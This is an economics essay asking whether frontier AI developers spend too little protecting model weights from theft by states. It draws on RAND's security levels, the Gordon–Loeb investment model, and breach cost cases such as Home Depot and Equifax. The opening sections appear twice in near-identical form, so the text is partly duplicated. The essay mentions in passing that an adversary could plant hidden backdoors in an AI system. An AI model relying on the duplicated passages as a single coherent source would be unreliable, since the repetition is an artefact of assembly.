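# Do AI Firms Underinvest in Security Against Nation-State Attackers? The Market-Failure Case

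## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. Each of these frontier developers pays to protect its own models from theft. Foreign intelligence services are among the likely thieves, and if one stole a model, much of the damage could fall on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. According to the market-failure case, developers therefore spend less on security than society should want, even when they act sensibly in their own interest.

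*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the argument in two parts. First, Nevo grants that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could do. For example, a foreign adversary could plant hidden backdoors in an AI system for use in a future war without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. The second part is that American developers are racing one another, so a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if the other market leaders don't do the same.

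The backdoor example involves sabotage, and it makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Theft is different, because a developer whose model a foreign state has copied may soon have to compete with a cheaper version of it. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding models in the memory of AI chips, makes this point about commercial thieves, arguing that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original provider's advantage. So the developer does lose something from theft, possibly a great deal. The argument depends on how that loss compares with everyone else's, and whether it is enough to make the developer buy the protection that everyone else would want.

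### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting those numbers. It produces a very large file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without training it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, sets out the economics. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those prices are now out of date, but the ratio of training cost to running cost shows why the weights are worth stealing. For what GPT-4 cost to train, a thief who had the weights could have run the model over roughly 12 trillion words. The thief needs only computing power and knowledge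 of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The developer can then neither monitor nor restrict what the thief does.

Theft of algorithmic secrets and distillation are both easy to confuse with theft of weights. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen weight file gives immediate, usable capability, while a stolen method helps only those who have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method may, however, serve them for several generations of models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some abilities and requires no break-in. The Chinese companies described in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns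 Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) sent their requests through ordinary interfaces, cloud services and proxies, so securing the weights would not have stopped them.

### Who would take it, and RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out five levels of security for model weights, from SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attack it should withstand. The estimates below of people, time and money come from the report's descriptions of each class of attacker.

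| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Degree of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers making wholly untargeted attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwarts them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwarts most |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far less money | Likely thwarts them |
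| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Likely thwarts most |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most |

State attackers appear in the last two rows, so "secure against states" can mean two different things. The top cyber powers can each run an SL4-type operation more than a hundred times a year. They reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets, and outsiders can only guess whether a given developer's weights are among them.

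A state has advantages over a criminal group besides money. It gives its people legal cover, can tap communications infrastructure, and employs officers trained in recruiting human sources and in physical break-ins. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack and judged eight of them feasible for states but likely infeasible for anyone below state level.

States also face different costs. Security teams often measure a defence by how much it would cost to break, such as the hundreds of thousands of dollars needed to buy or develop an exploit for a web browser. RAND warns that this measure is misleading for states, because a state keeps a stock of such tools and reuses them, so one more operation costs it far less than building the capability from nothing. States don't need the theft to make money either, so a defence that makes stealing a model unprofitable for a gang may not deter an intelligence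 service.

The scale is softer at the top than a numbered list suggests. RAND built it from interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Above that they split badly. Some thought that the measures for SL3 would suffice against every attacker; others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. (RAND has since argued, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, that proven technology is enough to build very secure sites for running models, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.)

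### Private and social optimum

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. A wood stove in a row of attached houses shows how an externality can lead to too little protection, and when it doesn't.

Suppose a chimney fire would cost the owner $100,000 and the neighbours $300,000. With no sweeping, the chance of a fire is 0.5% a year. One sweep a year brings it to 0.2%, two to 0.1%, and three to 0.08%. Each sweep costs $200. The first saves the owner an expected $300, so the owner buys it. The second would save the owner only $100, so the owner stops at one. But the second would save the owner and neighbours together $400, twice its price. A third would save them only $80, so it isn't worth buying.

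One sweep is the private optimum because it minimizes the owner's own expected costs. Two sweeps are the social optimum because they minimize everyone's combined expected costs. The owner therefore underinvests by one sweep. This is also a market failure if some attainable arrangement would do better, such as neighbours chipping in or a town rule that costs little to enforce. Even at the social optimum, one house in a thousand still burns each year.

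A large externality is not enough to show that anyone is underinvesting. If a fire would instead cost the owner $250,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the second sweep would save the owner $250, and the owner would buy it unprompted. Nobody would be underinvesting, even though the neighbours would still stand to lose $300,000.

The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let *s* be its spending on security, *p(s)* the chance of theft at that level of spending, *L* the developer's own loss and *E* the loss to everyone else. Then:

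- the private optimum is the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s) × L*;
- the social optimum is the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s) × (L + E)*.

The developer stops spending on security when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. The socially optimal level of spending is set by the same test applied to the total expected loss, including losses to others. The gap between the two levels depends as much on the slope of *p(s)* as on *E*. If a determined state would get in whatever the developer spends, *p* hardly changes and the gap closes, however terrible the theft would be.

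Nevo's point about competition enters through the cost of security instead. Security takes time as well as money, and a developer that ships a month late may lose customers to a rival. The developer counts those lost sales as a cost. Society mostly shouldn't, since the rival gains what the developer loses. So security can look dearer to the firm than it really is, and competition could hold spending down even if *E* were modest. (Not all of the delay washes out: if the slower model would have been useful to people, they lose a month of it.)

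The size of *E* also depends on whose losses it includes. A stolen model that strengthens a foreign company hurts the country it came from and benefits someone elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, takes a national view by listing national competitiveness, along with the developer's own business, among the things theft can threaten. A global count would subtract the benefits abroad and might produce a smaller *E*, unless the thief used the model for military or other dangerous purposes.

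### Insecure, underspending, in need of government

The claims that developers are insecure, that they spend too little on security, and that government should step in each need separate evidence, but it is easy to slide from one to the next, as Nevo's essay does. Nevo names externalities and competition as the obstacles, then cites the companies' published plans of the time as evidence. Nevo objects that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. If that reading of the plans is right, they are worrying, but they are evidence only about the level of protection, not about what a higher level would have cost or how much loss it would have prevented.

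A firm can spend the right amount on security and still be insecure, because complete protection may be impossible or may cost more than it saves. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The breaches alone don't show that those agencies spent too little. RAND says that its security levels don't by themselves imply what security anyone requires, and it acknowledges an ongoing debate about how far different models need securing, if at all. The absence of theft doesn't show that spending is adequate either, since a developer that has never lost a model may have underspent for years and been lucky.

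Showing that firms underspend isn't enough to decide what government should do. Officials may require the wrong measures, companies may comply only on paper, and enforcing a rule may cost more than the rule gains. In the row of houses, that would happen if an inspector cost $250 per chimney and the net benefit before that cost was $200. Private remedies, such as an agreement among developers or an insurer that charges careless clients more, may also close the gap.

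"Government should step in" can mean very different things. Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 and eventually to build government-owned facilities for it, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The proposal leaves open whether adoption "could be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily". This is mostly public provision, and one can defend it even if there is no market failure in company security budgets. States have always defended their citizens against other states, and a developer cannot buy classified intelligence about who is targeting it.

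### What would have to be true

The claim that developers underinvest needs four conditions to hold together:

1. A substantial part of the loss from theft falls outside the firm.
2. The firm ignores that part when it decides what to spend.
3. Extra spending would reduce the loss.
4. The reduction is worth its cost to society as a whole.

People find the evidence for outside losses the most intuitive part of the case, and I suspect this is why the other conditions get less attention than they need.

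## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each of these frontier developers pays to protect its own models from theft. Foreign intelligence services are among the likely thieves, and if one succeeded, much of the damage could fall on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. According to the market-failure case, developers therefore spend less on security than society should want, even when they act sensibly in their own interest.

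Sella Nevo makes the argument in two parts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. First, Nevo grants that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could do. For example, a foreign adversary could plant hidden backdoors in an AI system for use in a future war without affecting the company's peacetime profits. Second, American developers are racing one another, and a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if the other market leaders don't do the same.

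The backdoor example is a case of sabotage, which supports the argument a little better than theft does. A developer whose model a foreign state has copied may soon have to compete with that model at a lower price. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding models in the memory of AI chips, makes this point about commercial thieves, who could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and wipe out the original provider's advantage. So the developer does lose something from theft, possibly a great deal. The argument depends on how that loss compares with everyone else's, and whether it is enough to make the developer buy the protection that everyone else would want.

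### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them, and it produces a very large file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without training it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are out of date, but the gap between them shows why the weights are worth stealing. For what GPT-4 cost to train, a thief who had the weights could have run the model over roughly 12 trillion words. The thief would need only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights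 may reveal. The developer could then neither monitor nor restrict what the thief did with the model.

Theft of weights is easy to confuse with two other kinds of copying, theft of algorithmic secrets and distillation. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen weight file gives immediate, usable capability, whereas a stolen method helps only those who have the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it may serve them for several generations of models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies some abilities without a break-in, so securing the weights does not prevent it. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S.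 AI Companies* (2026), the companies sent their requests through ordinary interfaces, cloud services and proxies.

### Who would take it, and RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report ranks protection for model weights from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attack a system at that level should withstand. The estimates of people, time and money below come from the report's classes of attacker.

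| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Degree of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers making wholly untargeted attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwarts them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwarts most |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far less money | Likely thwarts them |
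| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Likely thwarts most |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most |

State attackers appear in the last two rows, so "secure against states" can mean secure against SL4-type operations or against SL5-type ones. The top cyber powers can run SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year. They reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets, and outsiders can only guess whether a given developer's weights are among them.

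States have advantages over criminal groups besides money. A state gives its people legal cover, can intercept communications infrastructure, and employs officers trained to recruit human sources and carry out physical break-ins. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack and judged eight of them likely infeasible for anyone below state level but feasible for states.

States also face different costs. Security teams often measure a defence by how much it would cost to break, such as the hundreds of thousands of dollars needed to buy or develop an exploit for a web browser. RAND warns that this measure is misleading for states, because a state keeps a stock of such tools and reuses them, so one more operation costs it far less than building the capability from nothing. A state doesn't need to profit from the theft either, so a defence that makes stealing a model unprofitable for a criminal gang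 may not deter an intelligence service.

The scale is softer at the top than a numbered list suggests. RAND built it from interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Above that they split badly. Some thought that the measures for SL3 would suffice against every attacker; others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. (RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* holds that proven technology is enough to build very secure sites for running models, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.)

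### Private and social optimum

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The example of a wood stove in a row of attached houses shows how an externality can lead to too little protection, and when it doesn't.

Suppose a chimney fire would cost the owner $100,000 and the neighbours $300,000. The chance of a fire is 0.5% a year with no sweeping, 0.2% with one sweep a year, 0.1% with two and 0.08% with three. Each sweep costs $200. The first saves the owner an expected $300, so the owner buys it. The second would save the owner only $100, so the owner stops at one. But the second would save the owner and neighbours $400 in total, twice its price. A third would save them only $80 in total, so it isn't worth buying.

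One sweep is the private optimum, the spending that minimizes the owner's expected costs, while two are the social optimum, which minimizes everyone's combined expected costs. The owner therefore underinvests by one sweep. This is also a market failure if some attainable arrangement would do better, such as neighbours sharing the cost or a town rule that costs little to enforce. Even at the social optimum, one such house in a thousand catches fire each year.

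If a fire would instead cost the owner $250,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the second sweep would save the owner $250, and the owner would buy it unprompted. The neighbours would still stand to lose $300,000, but nobody would be underinvesting. A large externality is therefore not enough to show that someone is spending too little.

The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let *s* be its spending on security, *p(s)* the chance of theft at that level of spending, *L* the developer's own loss and *E* the loss to everyone else. Then:

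- the private optimum is the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s) × L*;
- the social optimum is the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s) × (L + E)*.

The developer stops spending on security when another dollar would lower its own expected loss by less than a dollar, but society would want it to continue until the same is true of the total expected loss. The gap between these two spending levels depends as much on the slope of *p(s)* as on *E*. If a determined state would get in whatever the developer spends, more spending hardly changes *p* and the gap closes, however much harm the theft would do.

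Nevo's point about competition enters through the cost of security instead. Security takes time as well as money, and a developer that ships a month late may lose customers to a rival. The developer counts those lost sales as a cost. Society mostly shouldn't, since the rival gains what the developer loses. So security can look dearer to the firm than it really is, and competition could hold spending down even if *E* were modest. (Not all of the delay washes out: if the late model would have been useful to people, they lose a month of it.)

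*E* also depends on whose losses are counted. A stolen model that strengthens a foreign company hurts the country it came from and benefits someone elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, takes a national view when it lists national competitiveness, along with the developer's own business, among the things theft can endanger. Someone who counts the whole world's welfare would subtract the benefits abroad and might reach a smaller figure, unless the thief used the model for military or other dangerous purposes.

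### Insecure, underspending, in need of government

"Developers are insecure", "developers spend too little" and "government should step in" are separate claims, and each needs its own support. Nevo's essay shows how easy it is to move from one to the next without that support. It names externalities and competition as the obstacles, then offers the companies' published plans of the time as evidence. Nevo objects that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. If Nevo reads the plans correctly, they are worrying, but they are evidence about the level of protection, not about what a higher level would have cost or how much loss it would have prevented.

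A firm can spend the right amount on security and still be insecure, because complete protection may be impossible or may cost more than it saves. RAND's examples of organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies. The breaches alone don't show that those agencies spent too little. RAND says that its security levels don't by themselves imply what security anyone requires, and it acknowledges debate about how much security different models need, if any. Conversely, a developer that has never had a model stolen may have underspent for years and been lucky.

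Underspending alone doesn't settle what government should do. Officials may require the wrong measures, companies may comply only on paper, and enforcement may cost more than the rule gains, as it would in the row of houses if an inspector cost $250 per chimney and the net benefit before inspection was $200. Private remedies, such as an agreement among developers or an insurer that charges careless clients more, may also close the gap.

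"Government should step in" can mean very different things. Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 and eventually build government-owned facilities for it, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo writes that adoption "could be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily". This is mostly public provision, which one can defend even if there is no market failure in company budgets, because protecting citizens against other states is ordinary government work and a developer cannot buy classified intelligence about who is targeting it.

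### What would have to be true

The claim that developers underinvest needs four conditions to hold together:

1. A substantial part of the loss from theft falls outside the firm.
2. The firm ignores that part when it decides what to spend.
3. Extra spending would reduce the loss.
4. The reduction is worth its cost to society as a whole.

Losses to outsiders can also affect the firm. Customers may leave after a breach, injured parties may sue, insurers may raise premiums, and some founders and employees may care about what a stolen model would do to other people. To the extent that these factors increase security spending, the developer already acts as if part of *E* were its own loss.

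Whether extra spending reduces the loss depends partly on how the attacker responds. A state that can't get the weights from one developer may turn to a less careful one, or steal methods instead. In that case the careful developer has protected itself and hardly anyone else. Spending on guards and hardware is also only part of the burden, since RAND expects researchers to make real sacrifices of productivity and convenience at the higher security levels.

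The answer may differ by security level. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that developers had not yet fully implemented, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Most were feasible within about a year. If theft would do serious harm, measures like these are plausibly worth several times their cost. The same may not be true of a sealed facility built for SL5. Someone could consistently hold that developers underinvest in access controls and are right not to build such a facility on their own.

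## Do firms in general spend too little on cybersecurity?

The economic case for expecting too little security predates concern about stolen AI models. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed bad incentives at least as much as bad technology for insecure computer systems. He argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them are not the ones who suffer when protection fails.

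Anderson's best example is cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually faced widespread fraud, while American banks had much less.

But the American banks also spent less on security than the European ones, and spent it better, so anyone comparing only budgets would have thought the American banks were negligent. The example is good evidence that liability makes firms careful, but it is no evidence that firms without liability have small budgets.

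An example that Anderson takes from the economist Hal Varian comes closer to underspending. A computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. A similar problem occurred on a large scale in October 2016, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). Attackers took over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords and used them to flood Dyn, a company on which Twitter, Netflix and other websites relied, with traffic. Makers of such devices often skimp on security to keep prices low. Much of the cost of the attack fell on Dyn, the websites and their users, who had no say in how the devices were built.

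### What a firm should spend for its own sake

Incentives suggest which way firms will err, but not by how much. For that, most of the literature starts from a model that two economists at the University of Maryland published a year after Anderson's paper. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, describe a firm's decision with four quantities:

- *L* is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks.
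- *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing to its existing protection.
- *z* is what the firm spends on extra protection.
- *S(z, v)* is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The examples below assume that an attack is certain, so *L* is the firm's loss from a breach, as in the previous section's formulas.

Without extra spending, the firm expects to lose *vL*. Spending *z* brings this down to *S(z, v) × L*. To find the private optimum, one needs a formula for *S*, and the simplest that Gordon and Loeb use is

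*S* = *v* / (*az* + 1)

Here *a* measures how effective the spending is. If *a* is 0.00001, spending $100,000 cuts the chance of a breach to half its original level, $200,000 to a third, and $300,000 to a quarter, so each extra $100,000 reduces the chance by less than the one before.

The firm's total expected cost is what it spends plus what it still expects to lose:

*z* + *vL* / (*az* + 1)

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to *z* is zero:

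1 − *avL* / (*az* + 1)² = 0

So (*az* + 1)² must equal *avL*, and the optimum is

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

If *avL* is 1 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number. Even the first dollar spent would save less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing extra.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm $800,000, the chance of one is 50%, and *a* is 0.00001. The firm's expected loss is $400,000 and *avL* is 4, so it should spend $100,000 on security. That halves the chance of a breach to 25% and the expected loss to $200,000.

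### Where the 37% rule comes from

The Gordon–Loeb model is best known for the result that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. With the formula above, the limit is lower. The optimal share of the expected loss *vL* to spend is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, where *x* is *avL*. This share peaks at 25%, when *x* is 4, as it is for the firm in the example. If that firm stood to lose $400,000 instead of $800,000, it should spend only about $41,000, or 21% of its expected loss.

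The higher figure comes from formulas in which spending reduces the probability of a breach faster. Raising (*az* + 1) to the power β gives a limit of (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is about 30% when β is 2 and approaches 1/*e*, or 36.8%, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb also found a limit of 1/*e* for a different family of formulas, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α has the same role as *a*.

A case mentioned by Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), shows where the *e* comes from. Suppose that each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*cz*). Reducing the risk to a fraction *u* of its original level then costs ln(1/*u*)/*c*. At the optimum the last dollar saves exactly a dollar, so *c* × *u* × *vL* = 1. Substituting for *c*, the firm spends *vL* × *u* ln(1/*u*), and *u* ln(1/*u*) is never larger than 1/*e*. The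 firm spends a small share of the expected loss *vL* if it leaves most of the risk in place, and also if it removes nearly all of it, because removing that much is only worthwhile when security is very cheap. The share is largest when the firm cuts its risk to 37% of what it was.

Gordon and Loeb stated the assumptions behind their result. The firm must be risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. It must already have basic protection, so the 37% limit applies only to additional security spending, not to the whole budget. It must also be able to add security in small increments, with no fixed cost. If the firm in the example had to pay $50,000 before its spending did any good, its best total would be $150,000, which is still worth paying even though it is 37.5% of the expected loss and therefore over the limit.

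They also assume that attackers don't change their methods in response, and they exclude national assets and catastrophic losses. Anyone who thinks the theft of model weights could be catastrophic therefore can't use the 37% rule to argue that a developer spends enough.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their general conditions, and it doesn't. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which drop some of the conditions. Willemson then gives counterexamples that meet all the conditions, with the best level of spending close to 50% of expected loss. If one also drops a smoothness requirement on the curve, the share can come close to 100%.

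Suppose that spending $95,000 would eliminate a $100,000 expected loss, with each dollar removing an equal share. Each dollar saves about $1.05, so the firm should spend the full $95,000. The 37% limit holds as long as no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Routine measures such as installing updates may well meet this condition. A sealed facility probably doesn't, since it protects very little until the last gap is closed. Willemson saw no reason to think that any formula in Gordon and Loeb's two families described a real system. That seems right, and it makes 37% a poor benchmark for a firm's security budget.

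In Gordon and Loeb's second family, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability and then falls. With *L* at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, the firm should spend on security only if its chance of a breach is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that, protection costs more than it saves. Their example is a company trying to sell one of its divisions. So many people know about the sale that watching them all would be too expensive, and the company is right not to try to protect the secret. An exposed asset with little protection may therefore reflect neglect or a sensible decision, and an outsider can't tell which from the exposure alone.

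### Adding other people's losses

The model of 2002 deals only with the firm's own losses, and Gordon and Loeb named externalities among the things that it left out. In 2015 they added them, in a paper with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. With *E* again as the loss to everyone else, the simple formula puts the social optimum at

*z* = (√(*av*(*L* + *E*)) − 1) / *a*

For the firm that loses $800,000 in a breach, the gap looks like this:

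| Loss to others | What the firm spends | What society would want | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $2.4 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $6.4 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $12 million | $100,000 | $700,000 | $600,000 |

When outsiders stand to lose $2.4 million, the firm is underinvesting in the strict sense. The $200,000 it doesn't spend would again halve the chance of a breach, from 25% to 12.5%, and save the firm and outsiders an expected $400,000 in total.

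The shortfall grows much more slowly than the harm. In the bottom row a breach costs society 16 times what it costs the firm, but the firm should spend only seven times as much as it does, because each further cut in risk costs more than the last. The limit of 1/*e*, where it holds at all, now applies to everyone's expected loss, so a dollar of expected loss to others raises it by about 37 cents. (That limits total spending, not the increase. A firm on the verge of spending nothing should respond to the first extra dollar of expected loss by spending about 50 cents.)

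The shortfall also depends on how well security works, and it can grow as security becomes less effective before it disappears. If security were a twentieth as effective, the firm should spend nothing for its own sake. With $2.4 million at stake for others, society wouldn't want it to spend anything either, so there would be no shortfall. With $12 million at stake for others, society would want it to spend about $1.6 million, so the shortfall would be more than twice what it was when security worked well.

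None of this supplies a value for *E*. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, looked at legal cases to get a rough idea of how large the outside losses are and how much of them the law makes firms bear. Legal cases are relevant because harm that a firm has to pay for is already part of its own loss. But they cover only harms that somebody noticed, traced to a particular firm and thought worth suing over, and espionage by a foreign state can easily meet none of these conditions.

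### What the cost figures can and can't show

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, made the best-known official argument that private firms rationally spend too little on cybersecurity because they ignore the harm to others. It estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016.

The estimate doesn't support the argument. It covers the damage that occurred with firms' existing security, and doesn't show how much of that damage firms could have prevented by spending more, or how much more they would have had to spend.

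The Council's account of spillovers comes closer to answering the question, since it deals with losses outside the firm. In 2014 thieves used a supplier's login to enter the payment systems of the American hardware chain Home Depot and took the details of some 56 million payment cards. The breach cost Home Depot about $300 million. Card issuers had to refund fraudulent charges and replace cards, which a trade association estimated cost them about $8 a card, or $440 million in all.

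If those figures are right and don't overlap, the total loss was about two and a half times the company's own. Under the simple Gordon–Loeb formula, a company that counted the whole loss would reduce its chance of such a breach to about 36% below the level it would choose if it counted only its own loss. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the formula fits Home Depot, and the figures may overlap. Home Depot also later settled with the affected credit unions, and anything it paid them moved some of the outside loss back onto the company.

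The Council's other main case is Equifax, a credit bureau that disclosed the theft of more than 140 million people's records in 2017. Over the next seven trading days, shares in two rival bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, fell by more than 18% relative to the market. Four financial firms that had dealings with Equifax fell by over 9%. These are real losses to people who had no control over Equifax's security, but they are a poor measure of *E*. The Council suspects that part of the rivals' fall came from fear of new regulation, and the rivals' share prices don't reflect what the people whose records were stolen lost.

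Estimates of the cost of a single incident vary widely. The Council used share prices to study 290 incidents at 186 listed companies between 2000 and early 2017, and estimated an average loss of $498 million and a median of $15 million. It also cites a survey of 254 fairly large companies by the research firm Ponemon, which found an average of $21 million, and one by the accounting firm PwC, which found an average of $2.7 million. Small-business owners in another survey reported an average of just over $7,000. These studies covered different kinds of firm and counted different losses, so they don't contradict one another. But they can't show whether firms underinvest, because none of them measured how much another dollar of security would have saved.

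In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm can suffer breaches and large losses without having invested too little in security. Yet they open the same article by concluding that many firms appear to invest too little, citing a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach within a year and those who put a figure on their losses reported an average of over $2 million.

To measure underinvestment directly, a researcher would have to compare similar firms that spend different amounts, see how much less often the bigger spenders suffer losses, and include the losses that breaches impose on outsiders. A simple comparison can mislead because firms with more to steal attract more attacks and also buy more protection, which can make it look as if spending causes breaches. Firms also have good reasons to keep their breaches quiet, so researchers see only some of them.

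The Council concedes that the lack of representative data makes it "next to impossible" to measure the cost of incidents accurately, or to determine whether the government needs to do more, even though its summary presents underinvestment as a finding. The general claim therefore rests on theory. I think the theory is good enough to show that underinvestment is likely wherever outsiders bear large losses and extra security would work, but not to show whether a typical firm should spend 10% more or three times as much.

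*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a Gordon–Loeb-type formula to a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its fees don't capture the whole benefit to its customers. The customers generally invest more than would maximize their industry's joint profit. The paper covers accidents such as toxic output and bad advice, not theft or catastrophic risks. It gives another reason to expect underinvestment by the supplier, but its results come from equations without data on actual budgets, so it doesn't measure the gap.

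### When more money is not the answer

Some of what firms already spend buys little protection. Anderson partly explains this with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose that half of the cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad ones remain and the price falls to $1,000. Likewise, if buyers of security products can't tell good protection from bad, they won't pay extra for good protection, and makers have little reason to supply it.

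Independent testing could help, but under the Common Criteria, the scheme Anderson criticizes most, the seller chooses and pays the tester and so has a motive to shop around for an easy one. Anderson also observes that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers, because they are unlikely to be fired for it if things go wrong.

In the Gordon–Loeb formula, this kind of waste means a low *a*. If the firm in the example could make its spending four times as effective, its own optimum would fall from $100,000 to $75,000, and its chance of a breach would fall from 25% to 12.5%. It would spend less and be safer, much like the American banks. If a regulator instead ordered the firm to spend $150,000 on the same poor products, the chance of a breach would fall only to 20%. For a firm with less at stake, more effective security can justify a bigger budget, because some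 protection that wasn't worth buying becomes worthwhile.

Anderson also doubted how much a defender could achieve by searching for flaws. In Anderson's example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, ten thousand times as long, will find thousands, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper has 10%, but the rates given there work out to 1%.) The remedies Anderson describes involve a different kind of spending, such as on a new programming tool that removes a whole class of bugs at once, or a security-critical core small enough to check thoroughly.

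Exaggerated losses can also make a reasonable budget look negligent. Gordon and Loeb point out that security vendors and consultants naturally emphasize how much a breach could cost, while the expected loss is typically about a tenth of that. If a consultant warns a firm of a $10 million loss that has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 million, and under the simple formula the firm should never spend more than $250,000. A firm that spent $200,000 might seem to be spending far too little to protect $10 million, when it was close to the most it could sensibly spend in its own interest.

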